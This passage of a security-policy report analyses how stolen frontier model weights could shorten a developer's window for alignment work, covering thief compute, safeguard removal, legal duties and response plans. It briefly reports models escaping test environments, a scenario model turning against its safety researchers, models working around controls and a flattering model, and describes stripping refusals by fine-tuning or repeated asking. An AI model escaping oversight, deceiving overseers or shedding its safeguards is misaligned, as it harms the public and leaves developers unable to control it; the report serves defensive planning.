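A thief also has no customers to serve. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between customers and research in 2025. If Developer A does the same and the thief uses all its computing for research, the thief has 14 percent as much research computing as Developer A, rather than 7 percent, and the 23 months fall to 16.

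Even taking this long, a thief could build the dangerous system before Developer A does. Developer A could do the same research in six months, but it plans to hold off on building that system and spend the window on alignment.

The thief's share of the world's computing is likely to shrink. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026. It also projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028, but the capacity of the world's largest site has been doubling every seven months. If that growth continues and the projection is right, Horinger will then have less than 3 percent of the largest site's capacity.

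Seven percent is more than enough for cyberattacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, an open model, built working attacks, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet shipped. With 7,000 copies of a stronger model, a thief could assign 20 to each target and attack 350 organizations at once. The thief would probably run out of people to choose targets and use the results before running out of chips.

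### Safeguards after a theft

The thief's copy lacks the account bans, monitoring and filters that Developer A applies on its servers. Even if a developer publishes filters with a model, anyone who has the model can trivially turn them off, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

A stolen model still has its trained refusals, but Casper and colleagues note that users have already produced thousands of versions of open text models with the safeguards disabled. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removal burdensome. It isn't very burdensome now, since safeguards barely hindered the testers who measured hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* at the UK AI Security Institute. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally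 refused a task, but complied after the testers asked a few more times.

Researchers who build safeguards meant to resist removal often report that their defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that outside testers have found the best ones last only several hundred steps. Unlearning, which means training a model to forget dangerous knowledge, tends to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites cases in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods.

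A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues found mixed results. Filtering out entire scientific fields seemed to make safeguards more durable, and in one case the filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used in training. But a version of filtering that OpenAI tested on its open model gpt-oss was ineffective. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examines one of the more encouraging results and concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering.

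Stronger safeguards of this kind would help against terrorists and criminals but would do little to protect the window. Developer A wants its model to be good at AI research, so it can't filter that skill out or train the model to refuse research tasks, and a thief who wants a research assistant has no such safeguards to remove.

Losing Developer A's oversight matters more. Developer A reviews what its research agents do, limits their permissions and tests each new version. The thief has to rebuild these safeguards or work without them, and this kind of model has already broken out of test environments at OpenAI. The thief's own changes could also make the model less safe, because even fine-tuning with no harmful purpose can bring out harmful behavior.

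### How quickly a stolen model ages

A stolen model gives the thief an advantage only until something equally good is free to download. On Epoch AI's general capability index, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. The gap was about 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, five months after the closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the true lag could be somewhat shorter or longer.

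The lag is a little longer in hacking. AISI measured it at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025, and Epoch AI measured 6 to 7 months in October. CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

A model stolen on the day of its public release would stay ahead of open models for roughly 4 to 7 months. If the thief took it three months before release, when Developer A began using it privately, the lead would last 7 to 10 months. The lead could last even longer if Developer A never released the model, because other companies could not train on its answers.

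The thief gets only the version of the model that existed at the time of the theft. In *AI 2027*, the American company updates its model every day, so the stolen copy begins to fall behind immediately. With only the weights, the thief also lacks the code and data that produced them, the practice tasks used in training, the tools that let agents run experiments, and the staff who know which methods failed. But as Banerjee notes, a thief who can steal the weights has probably taken many of the company's secrets too.

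Without its own code, tools and engineers, a criminal gang would find it very hard to develop the model further. A state whose companies already train models with more than 2 trillion weights has all three. It could fine-tune the stolen model or use it to generate training data for its own models. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China steals a model in February, and six months later it has tested the model, put it to use and begun training it further.

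As a stolen model ages, the thief's advantage over everyone else shrinks more than the danger does. A model that can do useful AI research this year will still be able to do it next year, when better ones exist. If a state needs a year to build something dangerous with the stolen model, and an equally good open model appears after six months, the state could have waited and used that one instead, so the theft brought the danger forward by about six months.

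### Three kinds of thief

| | Careful state | Careless state | Criminal group or leaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | From one large site to much of a country's chips | The same | Almost none, until others get the file |
| Controls on the model | Its own monitoring and testing | Very few | None that cover everyone who has a copy |
| Main danger | A smaller lead for Developer A | A successor that the state can't control | Cyberattacks and other misuse, then careless users with many chips |
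| Effect on the window | Narrows it | Closes it if the state has enough chips or the model is close to dangerous | Leaves it open if a gang keeps the file; narrows it, and may close it, if the file spreads |

A careful state would keep the model on an isolated network, monitor it and test each successor before relying on it. That is still controlled use, but under rules that Developer A didn't choose. Careful use could still do harm. The Cipher Brief points out that China's military already uses American open models and would probably use stolen ones. Careful use wouldn't by itself end the period of controlled use, but it would put a second project close behind Developer A, leaving both with less time for safety.

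A careless state might skip the monitoring because it is behind and monitoring slows the work. Suppose it has half of Developer A's computing, steals the model in month 3, and needs six months' worth of Developer A's research to build something it can't control. Based on the earlier table, it would finish between months 11 and 15, and Developer A would lose 9 to 13 of its 24 months. With 7 percent of the computing, the state would finish in month 26 at the earliest. To finish within the 24 months, a careless state therefore needs either many chips or a model that is already close to dangerous.

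A criminal group could do hardly any research with the model. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100 equivalent. At that price, a syndicate could buy about 13 with its whole budget of $1 million, too few to hold Developer A's model in memory. The group could rent chips, but it would earn more by using a few copies for extortion. The extortion could do a lot of damage without closing the window.

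If a group sells the stolen file widely, or an activist publishes it, the thief's lack of chips no longer matters. *AI Security Priorities* warns that someone could redistribute a version without safeguards at scale. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI was able to withdraw an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged self-harm, but can't recall its open model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month.

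After a leak, how long the model's use stays controlled depends on the most careless user who has enough chips. If ten governments or companies used the stolen model for serious research, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of building something it couldn't control, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 40 percent. A leak would also have a real benefit, because outside researchers could study the model and help make it safer, but this wouldn't restrain those ten users.

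### How the developer responds

A developer that has lost its lead may also rush. *AI 2027* gives the most detailed scenario of this. In February 2027 China, about six months behind, steals Agent-2, a model that triples how fast the American company improves its methods. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team and orders cyberattacks on the Chinese project. The attacks do no serious damage, because China has already cut its main site off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

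By August the Chinese company is two months behind. AI speeds up its research tenfold, compared with 25-fold for the Americans. It has also lost its last spy, so it will have to train its own models. In September the American company's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them, and ask the company to stop using it until they understand why. Those who want to continue point out that China is just two months behind.

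In the scenario, China's copy of Agent-2 gives the American company a reason not to pause, though it doesn't cause a catastrophe. That reason is weaker than it sounds, because a company working at half the leader's pace needs about four months to cover what the leader did in two. By the scenario's figures, the Americans could probably pause for three months and stay ahead, as long as nobody stole anything else. But people under pressure may not do that calculation, or may not trust the estimate of the rival's pace.

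The government in the story also takes tighter control, which helps in some ways. Employees need security clearances, and wiretaps catch the remaining spy. In Dean's supplement on security, the number of employees with access to recent secrets falls tenfold, to 200. Officials also plan to give the company its American rivals' data centers if its lead comes under threat. That would raise its share of the world's computing from 20 to 50 percent, compared with the Chinese company's 10 percent, and let it pause for longer.

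But better security doesn't necessarily bring more safety research. In the same story, the company sidelines or fires some employees who sympathize with AI safety because it fears they will become whistleblowers, and the British government's testers don't hear about the new models.

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, which makes its chain of events plausible but doesn't show how often governments would respond this way. The same theft precedes both of its endings, one in which the race continues and another in which the Americans slow down. A real theft might also push the two governments toward an agreement. If nobody discovers the theft, the developer won't respond.

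### Why a theft might be survivable

Much of the capability that a theft would spread will spread anyway. If open models catch up within 4 to 7 months, a thief who takes a public model gets only a short head start in return for years of preparation and a diplomatic risk. Chinese companies already use distillation to follow quickly. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that distillation also saves their scarce chips, because the American company's machines generate the training data. A thief who has the weights must use its own chips to generate that data.

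Defenders can also use a model once it spreads. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a criminal gang can.

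A government that stole a model would also have reasons to be careful with it. No government wants an AI that disobeys it, and one acting in secret would have a further reason to keep the file from spreading. This is probably the best argument that theft by a state would not end controlled use. But a state that wants control may not know how to get it. In *AI 2027*, the American company also wants models that obey it, and it has the best safety researchers and months of testing, but Agent-4 still turns against it. A thief that was behind and had fewer specialists would be more likely to lose control.

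In the argument about open models, theft matters less only because those models would end Developer A's exclusive use within months anyway. The argument is also much weaker for a private research model, since a company's best unreleased model could be further ahead than any of these figures suggest. AISI warns that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed ones made in April 2026.

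The chance that a theft closes the window therefore depends heavily on who the thief is. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the thief is a careful state, a 30 percent chance that it is a careless one, and a 10 percent chance that the file spreads. If the window closes in 10, 40 and 30 percent of those cases respectively, the overall chance is 21 percent. Swapping the odds of a careful and a careless state raises it to 30 percent. In most of the remaining cases the window narrows, because Developer A has a rival closer behind it and so has less time to spend on safety.

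## Choosing measures that lower the chance or limit the harm

Developer A can make theft slower and less likely, and it can decide in advance what to do if someone steals the model anyway. Some of these measures need only a management decision, while others need chips and buildings that don't exist yet.

| Measure | Time needed | Main cost | Attackers it mainly hinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people and copies | Weeks to months | Researchers wait for access, and fewer sites serve customers | Insiders, criminals |
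| Two-person approval | Weeks | Staff time | Lone insiders, thieves with one stolen account |
| Egress limits | Months | Staff must carry large files on drives | Anyone copying over a network, including states |
| Confidential computing | On sale for running models, less mature for training | Engineering work, harder troubleshooting | Cloud staff, intruders on the host machine |
| Secure weight module | Several years | A new kind of chip that can't train models | States, except through the model's answers |
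| Isolated SL5 site | One to five years or more | Buildings, vetting and slower research | Most state operations |

### Steps that take weeks or months

The easiest step is to let fewer people read the weights. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees of a leading American company worked with weights in their daily research in late 2024, and expected this to continue through 2025 because companies valued broad access more than better security. Researchers with less access have to wait for a colleague or an agent to run some experiments.

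Developer A also has to find every copy of the weights, including old backups. If four data centers each have an independent 5 percent chance of having the weights stolen, removing the model from two of them lowers the chance of at least one theft from 19 to 10 percent. Developer A gives up the customers those two sites could have served.

Two-person approval takes little staff time. If staff make 50 requests a day and a colleague spends ten minutes checking each one, the checking adds up to about one full-time job. Thiergart and colleagues want at least one of the two people to be a specially vetted custodian of the weights. The government catalog they based their draft on suggests rotating the approvers, which makes it harder for two people to conspire.

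An egress limit takes longer to set up because the company first has to learn what data normally leaves its systems. Dean considers restricting fast connections out of data centers the main challenge in reaching level 3. Of the quick steps, an egress limit is the most likely to slow state hackers who are already inside the network.

Companies are also restricting who can enter their offices. According to Constantin, Meta's superintelligence team works in a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These restrictions protect algorithmic secrets more than weights, which are usually stored in a data center elsewhere.

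### Protecting weights while the model runs

A chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, and confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected area of the processor. The chip sends a separate server cryptographic proof of which code it is running, and the server releases the decryption key only if that code is on an approved list. An intruder who controls the rest of the machine, or a cloud company's administrator, sees only encrypted data.

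Developer A can buy this technology now. *AI Security Priorities* reports that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use it in services for customers. But most current efforts cover running a finished model, while much alignment research involves retraining one. Security staff can't look inside the protected area, which makes faults and break-ins harder to investigate. Thiergart and colleagues add that an attacker might get data out by combining several individually approved operations.

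A secure weight module, which nobody has built yet, would go further. It would store the weights and do all the computing with them inside one tamper-resistant case, with no operating system to attack and only a few fixed commands. Banks keep cryptographic keys in similar devices, but those use fairly simple chips, whereas this module would need a full AI processor. *AI Security Priorities* cites estimates of 18 months to four years just to develop tamper resistance that could withstand an attack by a state, and puts the complete module several years from production.

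The module could run a model but not retrain it, so Developer A couldn't do all its research inside one. Developer A could still put the copies that serve customers in modules, which would leave far fewer copies to guard. Outsiders could still distill the model from its answers.

### Isolated sites and the time they take

An SL5 site keeps the weights in guarded buildings with vetted staff and no outside connection. Under the draft standard, researchers may not write and run code interactively on the machines that hold the weights, because every program there must first be tested and signed. To limit outgoing data, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the protected model could send out only a plan for an experiment, and a weaker model outside the enclave would carry it out.

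Estimates of how long SL5 takes differ mainly in what they assume about the starting point:

| Estimate | Assumption | When Developer A would finish if it started in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dean: about 12 months from level 3 to level 5 | Top government priority, and AI that is superhuman at security | Month 12 |
| SL5 Task Force: six months after deciding | Companies have prepared by 2028 or 2029 | Month 19 at the earliest |
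| *AI Security Priorities*: two to three years for SL4, at least five for SL5 | Private investment for SL4, government support for SL5 | Months 24 to 36 for SL4, the end of 2031 or later for SL5 |

Developer A shouldn't plan on 12 months. In Dean's scenario, the government makes security a top priority partly because China has already stolen the leading model, so the effort comes too late to protect that model. Dean also expects that protecting algorithmic secrets equally well will take until 2028.

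A company that orders buildings and protected chips only after it has a research-capable model will probably do most of its research without them. Developer A should therefore start the slowest measures at the same time as the quickest. Much of the early work, such as choosing a site, giving chipmakers requirements and starting to vet staff, costs far less than the finished facility, and Developer A can stop if it turns out not to need the facility.

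### How much delay to accept

The biggest drawback of strong security is that it slows research. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes security teams at AI companies as wanting more protection but trying not to slow development, and ynet warns that stronger security could cost the companies dearly. Strict rules can also make a company less attractive to talented researchers.

Faisal reports Anne Neuberger's complaint that the companies' security spending doesn't match their warnings. Her complaint is fair, because defenses built to stop only criminals are hard to reconcile with warnings that a model could help cause a catastrophe. A company can reply that if it alone slows down, a less careful rival may overtake it.

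In *ai companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team calls this an "incentive problem" but thinks people can solve it. *AI Security Priorities* adds that at the highest levels of security, each extra layer becomes much more expensive.

How much delay is worth accepting for better security depends on whether a theft would end useful controlled use. At a theft risk of 2 percent a month, Developer A can expect about 19 months of exclusive use out of 24. If new measures halve the risk, it can expect about 21 months. Counting only the research it completes before a theft, the measures are worthwhile if they slow the work by less than about 11 percent. If only a quarter of thefts would end useful controlled use, that limit falls to about 2.5 percent.

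Both figures leave out the catastrophe itself, which would mostly harm people outside the company. A government that counts this harm should accept more delay than a company that doesn't.

It also matters which research slows down. Developer A plans to hold off on building more dangerous models during the window, so it loses little if that work slows, but delays to alignment research are a real loss. If approvals or protected chips are scarce, alignment researchers should get them first.

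Even if security works, it may not prolong the period of controlled use for long. The November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues imply a 55 to 86 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks within 24 months, if the monthly chance stays constant. Perfect protection for Developer A's weights would not stop a rival from building such a system. Security is valuable mainly because it gives alignment researchers time, so most of that value is lost if they don't use the time well.

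### What governments can add

A government can warn a company that a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit its staff, which the company may be unable to find out on its own. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, who used to run the National Security Agency, but his experience can't replace current intelligence from the government.

Governments can also vet people more thoroughly. An ordinary commercial check covers criminal records and past jobs. An American security clearance also covers debts, foreign contacts and travel, and lying on the forms can be a crime. Clearances normally require citizenship, which would exclude many AI researchers. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that the government could instead run selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance.

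Sharing an SL5 site would spread its cost across several AI companies. The US Department of Energy's national laboratories, which already guard nuclear secrets, could host them. But a site holding several companies' models would be a more attractive target and would give the government more control over all of them. Such partnerships also need to last, and comparable government contracts often run for more than twenty years.

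*AI Security Priorities* argues that no commercial testing service can fully imitate a top-priority state operation, and therefore recommends that government teams test AI companies' defenses. Three of its twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies. That is a reason for caution about its advice on audits, but less so about this recommendation, because government testers would compete with Irregular.

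The agenda ranks a national deterrence strategy as its top priority. The United States would decide in advance how to respond to a theft of weights, for example with sanctions, and tell other governments enough to make the threat credible. Suppose a state expects to gain $12 billion from an attempt and sees a 25 percent chance of getting caught. The penalty would have to be about $48 billion to deter it, ignoring the cost of the operation. If the chance of getting caught were 60 percent, $20 billion would be enough. Better detection therefore strengthens deterrence as well as helping the victim respond. But a public threat also reveals to other states how valuable the weights are.

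### What the law requires

Companies still set most of the rules on weight security themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve developers that had published policies on severe risks, and these policies include information security measures. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues for a standard that also covers models a company uses only internally and requires, at minimum, protection against standard state operations (OC4). It notes that OpenAI already accepts in its policy that internal models may need more security than public ones.

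California and the European Union have gone further. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) also proposed a set of legal duties for the United States.

| | Status in December 2026 | Theft that a developer must report | Deadline | Security duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 1, 2026 | Unauthorized access to weights, or theft of them, that results in death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights |
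| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the binding AI Act | Serious security breaches, including a person or the model itself copying the weights out | Five days after learning of the breach | Developers state which attackers they defend against, including insiders |
| Anthropic's proposal | Not law | Any unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights | 15 days after discovery or a reasonable belief | A program that can withstand outsiders and insiders, with regular penetration tests |

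SB 53 has a large gap because its definition covers a theft of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a state copied Developer A's model and quietly used it for research, nobody would be hurt at first, so Developer A might have no duty under that definition to tell California. Anthropic's proposal would drop the condition. The company also asks Congress not to override state laws unless a federal law is at least as strong.

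Anthropic proposes that every covered developer run a security program robust to insider threats, although its own ASL-3 standard leaves out sophisticated insiders. Its support is more convincing because the company would have to improve its own security to comply.

The EU's AI Act itself requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. The Next Web reported in August that the European Commission could now fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it is less clear how far it applies to a research model that Developer A never sells. The code also lifts its security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, so the commitment could end partway through the 24 months if open models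 overtake Developer A's model.

None of these rules requires SL4 or SL5 by name. They would help most by making companies disclose weak security and report thefts, which a government needs to know about before it can respond.

### The day after a theft

Developer A needs to write its response plan before anyone steals the model. *AI Security Priorities* finds that existing plans cover data leaks reasonably well but mostly leave out stolen models. It recommends exercises that settle who has the authority to shut systems down. A security engineer who notices the transfer on a Saturday but lacks that authority may not reach an executive who can approve a shutdown until Monday.

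Detection helps most while the file is still being copied out. If a compressed copy takes 33 days to transfer and Developer A notices on day 10, the thief has about 30 percent of the file, and a partial copy normally won't run. Developer A can practice detecting theft by having trusted staff try to smuggle out a dummy file of the same size.

In the first hours, Developer A should cut outgoing connections, preserve the logs and affected machines as evidence, and replace logins and keys. If the thief took only an encrypted copy, destroying every remaining copy of the old key could make the file useless.

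Developer A should then tell federal investigators privately, even if no law requires it. An immediate public announcement would warn the thief, and the government may want time to watch what the thief does. Other developers need technical details quickly, because the same attacker may be inside their networks too. The Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's September report attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, so a 15-day deadline for sharing those details would be far too slow.

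Developers have faster channels for sharing information about threats. Meserole told Congress that the Frontier Model Forum's six member companies have a voluntary agreement to share it, and that many developers have their own channels to the US government. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Developer A should get legal advice on that question before it needs to share anything.

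Nobody can recall a copied model, but Developer A can still limit the damage in several ways:

- Find and remove the thief's access, so that the thief can't take newer versions or the methods for improving the model.
- Use the original to look for software flaws that the copy could find, and warn the companies that can fix them.
- Give the government an estimate of how much computing the thief needs, which could guide chip export controls.
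- Share safety findings that don't make the model more capable, including known ways in which it misbehaves.

The last item helps the thief, but a careless state is more dangerous if it doesn't know that the model sometimes works around its controls. Developer A would have to check each finding, since some safety research also makes models more useful.

After a theft, Developer A should base any change to its research schedule on who has the model and how many chips they have. A thief with half of Developer A's computing power could do six months of Developer A's research in 8 to 12 months. Developer A should then finish the safety methods it could use soonest and postpone projects that would produce results only in the second year. If the thief has 7 percent of the computing power, the same work would take at least 23 months, and Developer A has little reason to rush. In both cases, it should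 keep the tests that would reveal a dangerous model. It should set these rules before a theft, because afterward people may argue from fear of losing the lead.

### Applying this to Developer A

Suppose Developer A faces a 2 percent risk of theft each month. The quick steps take two months and cut the risk to 1 percent. An isolated site cuts it to 0.3 percent from the month after it opens. These values are invented, but they show how much timing matters:

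| Plan | Chance of theft in 24 months |
|---|---|
| No new measures | 38% |
| Quick steps only | 23% |
| Isolated site at the end of month 12, no quick steps | 24% |
| Quick steps, then the site at the end of month 19 | 20% |
| Quick steps, then the site at the end of month 12 | 16% |
| Isolated site ready before the 24 months begin | 7% |

On these figures, the quick steps alone lower the risk about as much as a crash government program that starts on the same day. A site that opens in month 19 lowers the risk by only three more points, so it is mainly useful for later models.

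In the first two months, Developer A should cut the number of people with access from 200 to about 20, remove the weights from its weakest cloud platform, require two approvals, rehearse a theft, and start measuring outgoing traffic so it can set a limit. Over the rest of the first year, it should move customer copies to confidential computing and put its research copies behind a hardware egress limit. In the first month, it should also start looking for a site, talking to chipmakers and asking for government help, because it can't put these off until the other measures are finished.

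Developer A could also delay training a stronger successor until the site is ready. A thief who got in before then would steal a less dangerous model, and alignment researchers could keep working with the current one. The delay would reduce Developer A's lead, and therefore the time it could later spend on safety without falling behind.
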